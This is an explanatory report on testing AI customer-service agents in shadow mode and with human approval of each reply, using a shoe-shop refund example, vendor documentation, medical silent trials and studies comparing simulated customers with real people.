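# Shadow-mode deployment of AI customer-service agents with human approval of each reply

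## What is shadow mode, and where does the human stand in it?

Shadow mode is a way to test an AI system on live work before anyone relies on it. In customer service, a company has an AI agent draft a reply to each message from a real customer, while people decide what customers receive. The agent is a language model that can use the company's knowledge and tools to write replies and to propose or take actions such as refunds. The company wants to find out whether the agent is good enough to answer customers alone.

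This report uses several terms from support work. A ticket is the record of one customer request in the support software. A resolution is the whole handling of one request up to its close, including any replies and actions, so a ticket with six messages yields one resolution. Closing a ticket doesn't prove that the customer got help. Das (2026), in *How To Scale B2B Customer Support With AI*, gives an example in which an AI agent attempts 100 requests, 60 customers confirm a fix and 10 return with the same problem, so the rate of verified resolutions is 50%. A request category is a group of tickets of one kind, such as order status or refunds. A handoff is the transfer of a conversation from the AI agent to a person. In the deployed system that *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes, that person sees the customer's question, the necessary context, the AI agent's attempted answer and the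 evidence behind it. The reviewer is the support worker who reads the AI agent's draft and decides what to send. The industry calls this worker an "agent", which makes some vendors' manuals hard to follow.

### One late refund, four arrangements

Suppose a shoe shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery. A customer writes on day 41 to ask for her money back, explaining that she has been in hospital and the shoes are unworn. She gets nothing under the published policy, but an internal rule lets support staff make an exception for illness up to day 45, for store credit only. The AI agent drafts a warm, well-written reply that wrongly promises a full refund to her card. Das lists refund exceptions among the requests that usually need more context or judgment than an AI agent has.

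In an offline test, the company gives the AI agent an old ticket that a support worker has already answered, with only the information that was available on the day the customer wrote. It then compares the agent's draft with what the worker did. My AskAI's *Testing*, a vendor's rollout guide, starts with a batch of old tickets from the company's own helpdesk. Some companies also use simulated customers, and *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how these put candidate agents through whole conversations before launch. In both kinds of test, only the testers read any bad promise the agent makes, and the company loses some testing time.

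Silent shadow mode runs the same test on live messages. While the customer waits, the AI agent and a support worker each write a reply, and the customer gets the worker's. The AI agent's reply, with its promise of a full refund, goes into a log. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on systems that learn from reward, calls shadow mode passive because the new system records what it would have done while the existing one still acts. If the worker misremembers the rule about store credit, the customer still bears that mistake, but the AI agent's mistake affects nobody outside the company.

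Silent arrangements differ in whether the worker can see the AI agent's text before writing her own reply. If she can't, her reply is an independent standard for judging the AI agent's. If she can, her reply may borrow some of the AI agent's wording or reasoning, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence that the AI agent's reply is good.

In approval mode, the worker mostly reads replies instead of writing them. CommSlayer's *AI agent got training wheels*, a product announcement to online shops, describes a setting in which the AI agent drafts every reply and plans every action, but nothing goes out until a person approves it. Suppose a draft offers a refund when the shop's rule is to give store credit. A reviewer who knows the rule may correct the draft before the customer sees it. But a reviewer on the sixtieth draft of the afternoon may see a courteous, fluent paragraph and approve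 it. The customer then has a written promise that the shop didn't mean to make. This is an escaped error, a wrong reply that reaches the customer despite review. It affects the customer first, and then the shop, which has to honour the promise or take it back. It also affects the reviewer if the reply carries their name, as a feature request to the messaging company Trengo specifies for a mode of this kind.

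Lishchynska (2026), in *AI Silent Mode*, an article for the AI consultancy BotsCrew, says this stage carries zero risk because a person catches whatever the AI agent gets wrong. This assumes a perfect reviewer. Real reviewers miss some errors, and how well approval works as a safeguard depends on how many they miss.

A canary release removes the reviewer for a small share of real customers, so the AI agent sends its replies to them directly. If the late refund falls into that share, the customer reads the promise before anyone at the shop does. This exposure is deliberate, and The Burning Monk's *Everyone knows Canary Deployments, but do you know the Dark Read pattern?* points out, about software in general, that users in the canary group feel whatever goes wrong. Langfuse, which makes software for monitoring AI applications, notes that reviewers' corrections had been the main signal of quality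 until this point, and the company loses that signal once the AI agent answers directly.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows who bears the loss when a chatbot gives a customer wrong information without human review. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. According to a chatbot on the airline's website, passengers could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare after booking, but this was wrong. CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information* reports that Moffatt applied within a week and the airline refused, and that when he sent a screenshot of the chat in February 2023, the airline conceded that the chatbot's words were "misleading" but still did not pay. Before the tribunal, the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from the bot. As the legal-news site Mondaq summarises the ruling,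 the tribunal found that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay $650.88 for negligent misrepresentation. This is a small-claims decision from one Canadian province, so it settles little law elsewhere, but it shows that the customer bore the loss for about fifteen months before the company was held responsible.

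### One name for two arrangements

Companies use "shadow mode" both for running the AI silently and for having a person approve each reply. In Champ AI's *Confidence Before Launch*, it means the AI practises on real tickets behind the scenes and people grade its attempts afterwards. Das uses the term the same way and treats private drafts for support workers as a separate stage, "agent assistance".

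Freshdesk's *Deploy Email AI Agent in shadow mode* is harder to classify. It promises that AI-generated responses never go to customers, but later explains how a support worker can click a button to copy the AI agent's draft into the reply editor, change it if necessary, and send it. The promise holds in the sense that the software sends nothing by itself. However, a customer may well receive the AI agent's reply word for word, so for her this is approval mode.

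Other names aren't much clearer. Lishchynska's "Silent Mode" is an approval arrangement, which she contrasts with shadow mode, where the output reaches no one. Open.cx sells an approval arrangement as "Assist Mode", and *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) calls a similar one a copilot.

| Source | Name for the arrangement | Can the AI agent's words reach the customer? |
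|---|---|---|
| Champ AI | Shadow Mode | No |
| Das | Shadow mode | No |
| Freshdesk | Shadow mode | Yes, if the reviewer inserts the draft and sends it |
| Lishchynska | Silent Mode | Yes, after approval |
| CommSlayer | Approve first mode | Yes, after approval |
| Open.cx | Assist Mode | Yes, after review |
| My AskAI | Co-pilot | Yes, after review |

The last column matters because customers see the AI's words only under the approval arrangement. A manager might report that the AI agent ran in shadow mode for a month and drew no complaints. If the arrangement was silent, the lack of complaints is no evidence about the AI agent, since no customer read its text. If it was approval mode, the lack of complaints is weak evidence about the AI agent and its reviewers working together, and it doesn't show how many bad drafts the reviewers had to fix.

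The conversations also differ. In approval mode, the customer's next message responds to the AI agent's draft or an edited version of it. In a silent run, the customer responds to the worker and never sees the AI agent's reply. So a buyer who hears "shadow mode" from a vendor would do well to ask whether a customer could ever read text the model wrote.

### Where the term comes from

In nearly all older uses of the idea, the system being tested runs silently. Before Facebook (2008) opened its chat feature to some 70 million users, it ran a "dark launch". Ordinary Facebook pages connected to the new chat servers, checked which friends were online and simulated sending messages, without showing anything on the screen. The engineers wanted to know whether the servers could handle the load, and the content of the messages didn't matter.

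Gottschling's *Best practices for monitoring dark launches* describes how a company can compare a new version of a service with the old one by sending the new version a copy of live traffic and returning none of its responses to users. A canary release can follow. Machine-learning teams adopted the same sequence. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study, reports that engineers described a "shadow stage" in which a model made live predictions that users never saw, before it was released to a small fraction of them. One engineer used shadow results to persuade product managers, and another used them to reject ideas that would have failed later. The engineers also knew that the shadow stage doesn't work when a model depends on users' reactions. Users can't react to a recommender system's suggestions, for example, if they never see them.

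Driver-assistance software added the comparison with a person. A Tesla post from September 2016, which Gizmodo reproduced, described a way to handle radar that could mistake an overhead road sign for an obstacle. The car's computer would silently compare when it would have braked with what the driver did, and upload the result. If several cars passed the sign safely, Tesla would treat that spot as harmless. In a later letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which Automotive Testing Technology International quoted in February 2018, Tesla used the phrase "shadow mode" for features that "run in the background without actuating vehicle controls". Customer service resembles the cars more closely than the chat servers, because the software is compared with a person doing the job. The comparison is less reliable in customer service, though, because a support worker's reply to the late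 refund may also be wrong, while a driver who passes safely under a sign has shown that braking was unnecessary.

Medicine has developed the silent arrangement furthest, under the name "silent trial". *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) defines this as integrating an AI system into the systems where it will operate without affecting patient care, and gives "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as synonyms. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' kidneys and predicts which have an obstruction that will need surgery. On held-out images from the original data, the model had a 0.90 probability of ranking a random obstructed kidney above a random unobstructed one. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it on new patients without showing clinicians the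 predictions. The score fell to 0.50, no better than chance, and the model labelled every kidney as obstructed.

The new patients were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, so the team gave the model age and side as extra inputs. That brought the score to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, because the original images were JPEGs and many of the new ones were PNGs. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs too, the score rose to about 0.85, and after retraining it reached about 0.91 in a second silent trial. Even then, the model flagged nearly half of the unobstructed kidneys. No test on the old images could have exposed the fault, and no clinician acted on the bad predictions while the team looked for it.

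A global review in *Nature Health* found that silent trials have no formal guidelines and that researchers differ widely in how they run them and what they measure, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Some of the trials reported figures that had no clinical use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another review, also judges the silent phase useful but not yet standardised.

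Medical researchers have been stricter than software vendors about who may see the output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British team that ran an AI system on chest X-rays in shadow mode and hid the results from radiologists and clinicians, partly to rule out automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's answer. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* treats silent deployment and human review as separate configurations that need separate evidence. A silent run can test the model's accuracy in the local setting. Once people read the output before they act, the model is part of the care they give, and close agreement between its scores and their decisions may reflect appropriate reliance or over-reliance.

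## What happens to each message during a shadow-mode rollout?

Suppose the shoe shop from the late-refund example receives 1,000 tickets on a typical day. Of the customers who write in, 500 ask about order status, 250 want to return something, 150 ask for a refund, 80 want to change their account details, and 20 have a safety or legal complaint. The shop and its figures are invented, but the steps its messages go through come from real products and deployed systems.

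### From the inbox to a draft

In Freshdesk, an administrator starts by choosing which mailboxes, support portals or web forms the AI agent will cover, and for which customers. Freshdesk's documentation of August 2026 then describes five steps:

1. A customer's email opens a ticket.
2. The software assigns the ticket to a support worker or team, as it did before the rollout.
3. If the ticket falls within the administrator's settings, the software assigns it to the AI agent too.
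4. The AI agent drafts a reply and attaches it to the ticket as a private note, which staff can see and the customer can't.
5. The support worker reads the note and uses it, changes it or ignores it.

Tickets that arrived before the administrator turned on shadow mode get no drafts, so the log leaves out every conversation already under way.

Step 4 has several parts, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the reply. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* describes a system in which a language model first sorts the message into one of seven kinds and rewrites it as a search query. The software searches the help articles three ways, once by matching words and twice by comparing meanings, and a second model ranks the 50 best results. Meanwhile, ordinary code checks the customer's account data against the company's rules. The language model receives the articles and the rule results together and chooses one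 of three actions: answer from a particular article, ask the customer for a missing detail, or hand the conversation to a person. Code outside the model limits how often the model can ask for details and controls whether a handoff goes ahead.

To answer the late refund request, the AI agent needs the delivery date, the published 30-day policy and the internal rule about illness. The date comes from the order system and the policy from a help page. If nobody has written the internal rule into the knowledge base, no search will find it, and even a very good language model will probably draft a wrong reply.

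Langfuse's *Customer support chatbot*, a worked example for software teams, describes a simpler agent. A customer gets a seat-limit error when trying to add a colleague to a shared workspace. The agent finds three resolved tickets about the same problem and two help articles, then looks up the account and sees that all ten seats are in use. It drafts a reply explaining how to free a seat or buy another. This takes 3.1 seconds, including 1.2 seconds for the searches and account look-up.

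### The private note and the approval card

In Freshdesk, the AI agent's draft appears as a highlighted note in a ticket the support worker already owns. She can copy the draft into her reply, rate it, or stop the agent from drafting on that ticket. If she does none of these and writes her own reply, the shop can't tell whether she read the draft and disagreed with it or never looked at it.

CommSlayer requires a reviewer to decide on each draft before it can go out. According to its setup guide, the approval card for each reply has three buttons. "Approve" sends the draft in the AI agent's name and keeps the agent on the conversation. "Adjust" moves the text into the reviewer's own reply box, where she can edit it and send it herself. "Handover" drops the draft and gives the conversation to the team. Waiting conversations collect in a queue, and any colleague with access to the inbox can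 decide on them.

Some drafts never get a decision. According to CommSlayer's *AI agent capabilities and actions*, if the customer writes again while a draft's card is awaiting approval, the software withdraws the card and the AI agent plans again with the new message. Slower teams will lose more drafts this way. The shop should count these drafts separately from accepted and rejected ones.

The two designs also treat handoffs and closures differently.

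| Event | Freshdesk's private note | CommSlayer's approval card |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts on the draft | The note stays in the ticket, and the customer gets nothing from the AI agent | The card waits, and the customer gets nothing |
| The AI agent hands the conversation over | The handover message becomes a private note | A handover with a message to the customer waits for approval; one without a message goes through at once |
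| The AI agent reaches the point of closing the ticket | The closing message becomes a private note, and the ticket stays open | The AI agent closes the ticket without waiting for approval |

Closing a ticket doesn't send the customer a message, but it can lead the shop to stop working on her problem. In CommSlayer, closing a conversation also removes any cards still waiting on it. If the AI agent closed the late-refund ticket by mistake, the draft would disappear from the queue without a reviewer having to approve anything. A shop that uses this design should check a sample of closed tickets as well as the drafts.

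Freshdesk's AI agent doesn't draft replies on topics that the administrator has disallowed. If the shop disallows safety and legal complaints, of which it receives 20 a day, a month of shadow mode will give it some evidence about whether the AI agent recognises these complaints, but none about how it would answer them. Outside business hours, the AI agent adds its handover message as a private note, which the customer doesn't see.

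Shadow mode in Freshdesk also adds two events that can trigger a company's automation rules, one when the AI agent adds a draft and one when it marks a message as near-certain spam. If the shop builds rules on these events, it needs to check that none of those rules emails the customer.

Once the agent goes live, Freshdesk assigns the ticket to the AI agent alone and disables the support worker's reply box. The worker can take the ticket back at any time, but the software then permanently discards the AI agent's unfinished draft. Shadow mode tests the drafts under near-live conditions, but it gives workers no practice at taking tickets back.

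### Refunds, cancellations and other actions

An AI agent may also look up orders, cancel them and pay refunds. Of these, only look-ups can run live in shadow mode, because they change nothing. The agent needs them to answer questions about where a parcel is. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, likewise bars agents in shadow mode from writing to outside systems or doing anything irreversible.

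CommSlayer lets the AI agent look up orders, products and help articles without approval. A person must approve refunds, cancellations, subscription changes, private notes and labels. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* describes a system at the company T-Tech that navigates the support software's screens for the worker. The system can take steps on its own if they affect neither the customer nor the company, but it stops for approval before it sends a message or ends the conversation.

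A company can also require approval for some actions and not others. CommSlayer has a switch for this on each action. In *Actions and approvals*, a manual from another vendor, eesel, each action can be set to run automatically, require approval first or stay off. Sending a public reply to the customer is one of the actions that can require approval.

Reviewers need to know exactly what they are approving. When they approve an order cancellation by CommSlayer's AI agent, they also approve a full refund and the agent's decisions about whether to restock the goods and whether Shopify, the software that runs the online shop, emails the customer. For refunds without a cancellation, the company sets limits in advance: a maximum percentage, a maximum amount, and daily caps on the number and total. The agent can't exceed these, so they limit the damage from a hasty approval.

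The reply and the action also have to agree. Suppose the AI agent plans an $80 refund and drafts "I've refunded $80 to your card." If the reviewer rejects the refund but approves the reply, the customer reads about a refund the shop never made. It is safer to decide on the refund first, run it, and then have the AI agent write the reply from the actual result. In a silent run, the refund never happens. The software can return a fake success so that the agent can continue, but the log must then mark the result as simulated, because someone reading it later may otherwise believe the shop paid.

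The block should sit outside the language model, because an instruction such as "don't issue refunds" works only as long as the model follows it. *Safe Outputs*, part of the manual for AI agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, describes a firmer arrangement in which the agent has permission only to read. The agent submits a request for any change, and a separate program with its own permissions carries it out. A shop could set up refunds the same way, so that the AI agent cannot pay anyone directly.

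The shop can still preview an action it has blocked. GitHub's *Staged Mode* describes a setting in which the agent does all its work, but the software shows each change, with every field filled in, instead of making it. For the late refund, the preview would show the order number, the amount and the payment method, so the reviewer could see at once that the agent had chosen the customer's card when the rule allows only store credit. The setting can also cover a single risky type of action while the others run normally.

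A preview can't show whether the refund would work. The AI agent may lack the right permission in the payment system, or two reviewers may press "Approve" at the same moment and pay the customer twice. To find such faults, the shop has to run the real action on a safe target, such as a test store with made-up orders. According to GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a preview is usually enough when the main risk is bad judgment, while a safe target is for testing permissions, duplicates and simultaneous changes. Confusingly, GitHub calls testing on a safe target "shadow evaluation".

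CommSlayer's "Playground" falls in between, letting an administrator test the AI agent against real customer records while only simulating changes to orders. The shop can safely check the agent's choices this way, but the test wouldn't reveal a double payment because no payment takes place.

### What each log entry must hold

The shop needs a record for every draft, with enough detail for someone to work out later what went wrong and where. The entry for the late refund would look like this.

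| Part of the entry | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Versions | The model, the prompt and the state of the knowledge base at that moment |
| Evidence | The customer's message, the order record with its delivery date, and the help articles the search returned, with their scores |
| Proposal | The draft, the choice to answer instead of asking or handing off, and the planned refund with its amount and method |
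| Review | Who decided, what they chose, and why they changed or rejected the draft |
| Result | The reply the customer received and any action that ran |
| Time | When the draft appeared, when the reviewer opened it and when they decided |

The versions matter because the AI agent can change during the test. When CommSlayer's agent asks the team a question, the software automatically saves the answer for use in later conversations. CommSlayer also offers to save a reviewer's correction as new knowledge. These additions are useful, but they mean the agent has information on Friday that it lacked on Monday. If the shop pools a week of drafts without recording the changes, its figures will combine results from slightly different agents.

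The evidence lets the shop find the step that failed. In *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, the search put the right help article somewhere in its top 50 results for 97% of 309 past questions, but the ranking model put that article first only 56% of the time. The language model then read the top 20 and chose correctly in 81% of cases. Swapping in a different language model changed that last figure by less than one percentage point. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* concluded that the ranking was the main problem. After the ranking model was retrained, the share of conversations the system handled correctly rose from 86.5% to 88.5% on a separate set of 200, a gain of four conversations. The gain and the sample are both small, but a log of only the final replies would have given no reason to examine the ranking.

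In a simpler example from Langfuse, reviewers suddenly start correcting many drafts about troubleshooting. Each log entry lists the agent's sources, so the team can see that the agent keeps citing an outdated screen because its index of help articles is old. Reviewers make fewer corrections after the team refreshes the index. Without the source lists, the team might have spent the week rewriting the prompt.

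The reasons for changes are harder to collect, because reviewers are busy. At Airbnb, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, asked 40 support workers to record four things while they answered real customers:

- which of two drafts they preferred
- whether they used it and why
- whether the sources were relevant
- what knowledge was missing

Each worker did this for about 11 cases a day and stayed about as productive as colleagues who recorded nothing. But these customers wrote through a messaging channel where Airbnb had hours to reply, so the result may not carry over to live chat.

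The researchers then compared notes that workers made during about 2,000 cases with notes they made afterwards. Human and automated checkers judged whether each note fitted what the worker had told the customer. Notes about missing knowledge fitted 76.5% of the time when workers wrote them during the case and 63.9% when they wrote them afterwards. The delay made almost no difference to the other three kinds of note. So a reviewer handling the late refund should write "the illness rule isn't in the knowledge base" straight away and can leave the other notes until she has answered the customer.

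The log should also separate errors from matters of taste. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, T-Tech analysed 9,370 suggestions that reviewers had rejected over four days. An estimated 37.2% of the rejections came from reviewers' preferences or optional steps. If the shop records only "rejected", it will count these as failures of the AI agent. A short list of reasons, such as "wrong fact", "wrong policy", "missing information", "tone" and "my preference", would fix most of this.

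GitHub also recommends saving the AI agent's proposal when the agent makes it, rather than reconstructing it later. This applies equally well to customer support. If the shop reran the agent a week later, the parcel might have arrived, and the agent would write a different reply. GitHub's other recommendation, which is just as relevant here, is to record whether a person or a program made each later change. If the shop's software adds a signature to every outgoing email, every sent reply will differ from its draft, and a careless comparison will wrongly count them all as edited by reviewers.

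Commercial activity logs often hold less than this. eDesk's *AI Agent activity log* has columns for the time, ticket, mode, type of reply and number of gaps in the agent's information. HappyFox's *How to view logs of an AI Agent's actions* lists the ticket, the action, its status and the time it finished. In the conversation logs of Freshworks, which makes Freshdesk, an administrator sees the conversation number, customer name, status and time of the last update, and can open the full conversation. None of these columns records the model or prompt version, or a reviewer's reason for changing a draft. A buyer should ask whether the vendor can export that information and, if not, plan to record it separately.

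### Measures from the log

The simplest measure is the acceptance rate, the share of drafts that reviewers send unchanged. The edit rate is the share they send after making changes. Reviewers reject the remaining drafts and write their own replies instead. In another invented example, the shop's AI agent hands off all 20 complaints one day and drafts one reply for each of the other 980 tickets.

| Request category | Drafts | Sent unchanged | Edited | Rejected | Acceptance rate |
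|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 500 | 450 | 40 | 10 | 90% |
| Returns | 250 | 175 | 60 | 15 | 70% |
| Refunds | 150 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 40% |
| Account changes | 80 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 50% |
| All drafts | 980 | 725 | 185 | 70 | 74% |

The overall rate of 74% mostly reflects order status, which makes up half of the drafts. If a sale doubled the number of order-status questions and nothing else changed, the overall rate would rise to 79% even though the AI agent had not improved, and the rate for refunds would still be 40%. Langfuse therefore suggests looking at each category before letting the agent answer customers directly. It notes that a company can automate the categories that are ready while reviewers continue to check the rest.

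Acceptance rates also vary by type of action. T-Tech's reviewers accepted 91.7% of suggested transfers and 84.8% of suggestions to close a chat, but only 50.8% of suggested messages. A vendor that counts clicks and transfers along with messages can therefore report a much higher acceptance rate than one that counts only messages. The shop should count replies to customers separately and remember that an approval doesn't prove the reviewer read the draft carefully.

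Edit distance measures how much a reviewer changed a draft by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn it into the sent reply. The usual version, Levenshtein distance, counts characters, but words make an easier example. If the AI agent drafts "We will refund the full amount to your card" and the reviewer changes it to "We will refund the full amount as store credit", she has replaced three words, so the distance is 3. Dividing by the nine words in the reply gives 0.33, which lets the shop compare short replies with long ones.

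Now suppose the draft is "Your order left our warehouse today", and a reviewer sends "Good news, Anna! Your order left our warehouse today and is on its way." She added eight words and the longer version has 14, so the result is 8/14, or 0.57. By this measure, her change is bigger than the one in the late-refund example, even though Anna learns nothing important from it and the customer with the late refund gets store credit instead of money.

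So the shop also needs to check whether the draft and the sent reply contain the same decision and terms. Someone reduces each reply to those parts and compares them. Anna's two replies match, but in the late refund the draft comes down to "refund, full amount, card" and the sent reply to "refund, full amount, store credit".

Reviewers sent 60 of the shop's 150 refund drafts unchanged, an acceptance rate of 40%, and edited another 60. If 45 of those edits changed only the wording, then 105 drafts, or 70%, made the same recommendation as the reply that went out. This counts all 30 rejected drafts as mismatches, which is probably too harsh given how many of T-Tech's rejections were about preference.

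In a silent run, workers don't approve the AI's drafts, so the company compares each draft's recommendation with the one in the worker's own reply. When the two differ, someone has to find out which was right.

The shop can also compare the sources the AI agent cited with those the worker cited. Zhao and colleagues measure the overlap as the number of sources both cited, divided by the number at least one of them cited. If the AI agent cites articles A and B and the worker cites A, C and D, they share one article out of four, so the score is 0.25. This score alone isn't a good test of whether a reply is right. After retraining, Airbnb's system scored only 0.134 on this measure but 0.882 for correct replies. One likely reason is that several articles often support the same answer.

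Handoffs need two figures, because the AI agent can hand over too much or too little. Suppose that on another day the only tickets that need a person are the 20 safety and legal complaints. The AI agent hands off 18 of them, along with 12 order-status questions that it could have answered. Then 18 of the 30 handoffs were necessary, or 60%, and 18 of the 20 tickets that needed a person reached one, or 90%. A low first figure means the AI agent is wasting workers' time. The second figure falls when the AI agent drafts a reply to a complaint instead of handing it off, as it did for two customers here, and the shop then depends on the reviewer to notice.

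Finally, the shop has to decide whether to count replies or resolutions. A customer with a return may need four replies, and one wrong reply can spoil the resolution. In an early test on 200 recorded conversations, the system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* was right on 89.8% of the customers' messages but on only 79.0% of whole conversations. If the shop wants to know how many customers the AI agent could have helped from start to finish, it should measure accuracy on whole conversations.

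## What does real traffic show that offline tests miss?

A company can work out many of the same figures by running the AI agent on old or invented conversations. These offline tests are cheap, but test conversations differ from live ones, sometimes enough to change a launch decision.

### Three kinds of offline test

A team replaying past tickets can judge the AI agent against what support workers did or against the company's procedure. Gradient Labs, a London company that builds AI agents for banks, uses the procedure. It checks whether the agent takes the right path from start to finish, according to *Gradient Labs gives every bank customer an AI account manager* (2026), a customer story by OpenAI, which supplies its models. In an early test, the best model took the right path 97% of the time, and the closest rival provider reached 88%. If a customer reports a stolen card, the agent must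 confirm who is calling before it freezes the card. An agent that froze the card first would fail, even if the customer got the right result.

A replay works only if the standard for comparison is right and the customer's later messages still make sense after the AI agent's reply. Often those messages no longer fit. If the worker asked for an order number and the AI agent asks for a photo of the shoes, the customer's next recorded message answers the worker's question instead of the agent's. Some testers avoid this problem by scoring a single reply. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) scores single replies to questions about referral programmes, and acknowledges that this can't measure how often the agent resolves a whole request.

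Staff can write a test set of questions and expected answers by hand and rerun it after every change to the agent. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends such sets for catching known faults, and live monitoring for faults that nobody anticipated. A hand-written set covers only the questions and phrasings that its writers expect from customers.

In the third kind of test, a second language model plays the customer. The tester gives it a goal, such as exchanging a pair of shoes for a larger size, and it holds a full conversation with the AI agent. Unlike a recorded customer, a simulated one can respond to whatever the agent writes. The results are useful only if the simulated customer behaves enough like a real one.

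τ-bench ("tau-bench") is a widely used public test of this kind. As *CAST* (2026) describes it, the test has 115 tasks at an invented shop with 1,000 orders and 50 tasks at an invented airline with 2,000 reservations. At the shop, the agent has 15 tools, seven of which can change records. It passes a task if the database ends up in exactly the right state and the customer has received the necessary information. A stricter score, pass^k, requires the agent to succeed in all k attempts at the same task. If attempts are independent, an agent with an 80% chance of success on each would score about 41% for four attempts.

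Later versions broaden the test. τ²-bench adds a telecoms company and lets the simulated customer take actions too (*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, 2026), so the agent may have to talk them through a fix. τ-trait gives simulated customers different personalities and adds telecoms and remote healthcare. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) used a language model to create a new set of harder, more varied tasks for only $725.

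### Simulated customers and real people

Two studies from 2026 kept the AI agent and the tasks the same but replaced the simulated customer with people.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people online to play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks. Three separate groups covered every task. The same agent served these people and 31 simulated customers, each run by a different language model. It completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models were easier customers than the people were.

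The differences in behaviour were large. These figures compare people with one of the simulated customers, run by GPT-4o:

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| were short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| were polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| expressed uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switched to a new approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The researchers detected these features mostly with word lists and text patterns, so the percentages are approximate. They also found that simulated customers often give their full name, email address and order number at the start, while a real person may just ask for help with a return and give a first name. An agent that has only dealt with customers who give these details at the start has had little practice asking for them.

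τ-bench's automatic score also disagreed with the people who took part. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that it had failed to be successful, and 33% of those that it had passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Neither judgment is always the right one for a company. A customer who gets a refund that the policy forbids may well call the conversation a success.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that the agent's success rate on the shop tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% when they changed only the model that played the customer. A vendor could therefore raise its score by several points without improving its agent.

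They then gave 18 of those tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose tasks that evenly covered six levels of difficulty, from those the agent had failed in all five runs with a simulated customer to those it had completed in all five, so the average with simulated customers was 50% by design. The average with American participants was 45.2%, close to 50% because larger errors in both directions partly cancelled out. The agent completed 30.8% of the attempts at the hardest tasks, which it had never completed with the simulated customer. Some of that gap is probably chance, since an agent that fails a task five times in a row may still complete it later. On tasks it had completed in three runs out of five, it completed only 39.0% of the attempts with people.

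The agent also completed a larger share of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though there were only 22 African American Vernacular English speakers in that age group. A company that tests with one polite, standard-sounding simulated customer would miss this gap.

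The reasons for failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. In most of the failed conversations with people, the trouble began with the customer, who was unclear, misunderstood something or followed only part of the instructions. If the shoe shop tested only with simulated customers, it might spend weeks improving the agent's use of tools when the bigger problem was its handling of unclear requests.

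The people in both studies were playing a part and hadn't really lost money or just come out of hospital, so real customers may be harder still. Making simulated customers more realistic is also difficult. When Zhou and colleagues told one model how people behave, some features improved, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. They suggest using simulated customers to compare many agents, then checking a smaller set of tasks with people.

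### Requests that test sets leave out

Offline tests often contain a different mix of requests from real traffic. For example, the offline test in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* contains only requests that an earlier bot had handed to people, so it leaves out those the bot had handled alone.

Suppose the shoe shop tests its AI agent on 100 old tickets from each of four request categories. The agent gets 95 right on order status, 85 on returns, 60 on refunds and 70 on account changes, an average of 77.5%. But about half of the shop's drafts concern order status, so the agent would get about 85% right on the shop's usual mix of requests. The shop can make this correction itself if it knows the mix, and Gradient Labs works out the mix from a bank's past support data. The shop can't correct for a category that is missing from the test. If its courier goes bankrupt on Monday, for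 example, customers will ask about it that afternoon, and no old ticket will resemble theirs.

Test sets also lose awkward messages when people tidy them up. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* started with 1,427 customer messages from past conversations and had 581 left after cleaning the data, removing duplicates and keeping only messages that matched a help article. It later dropped 14 of 506 training examples, some because the customer had raised several unrelated problems and the label had room for only one. Dropping them makes sense for training, but a company that cleaned its test set the same way would lose its multi-part messages. A customer of the shoe shop might write that her left shoe has split, her discount never arrived and she has a new email address. If the AI agent answers only the first point in a silent run, the worker's fuller reply shows what it missed.

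Vague messages cause two opposite mistakes, and *Evidence-in-the-Loop* gives an example of each. One customer wrote that money had disappeared after a transfer between two accounts. The system answered from a narrow article about transfers when it should have asked a question. When another customer asked to unfreeze a withdrawal, the system asked a generic question even though a suitable article existed. To tell the two situations apart, a tester needs messages as unclear as the ones customers send.

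Rare requests are harder to collect. If one ticket in 1,000 concerns an allergic reaction to shoe glue, a replay of 200 tickets has only an 18% chance of including one. The live inbox, with 1,000 tickets a day, would receive about one a day. For something that happens once a year, an invented conversation is a better test than waiting for a real one. Gradient Labs invents conversations for its rare cases before it deploys anything.

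### Knowledge that nobody has written down

In the late-refund example, workers knew the rule about illness, though it wasn't written anywhere. A replay can show that a worker once offered store credit on day 41, but not why. The easiest way to find out is to ask her while she is handling the case.

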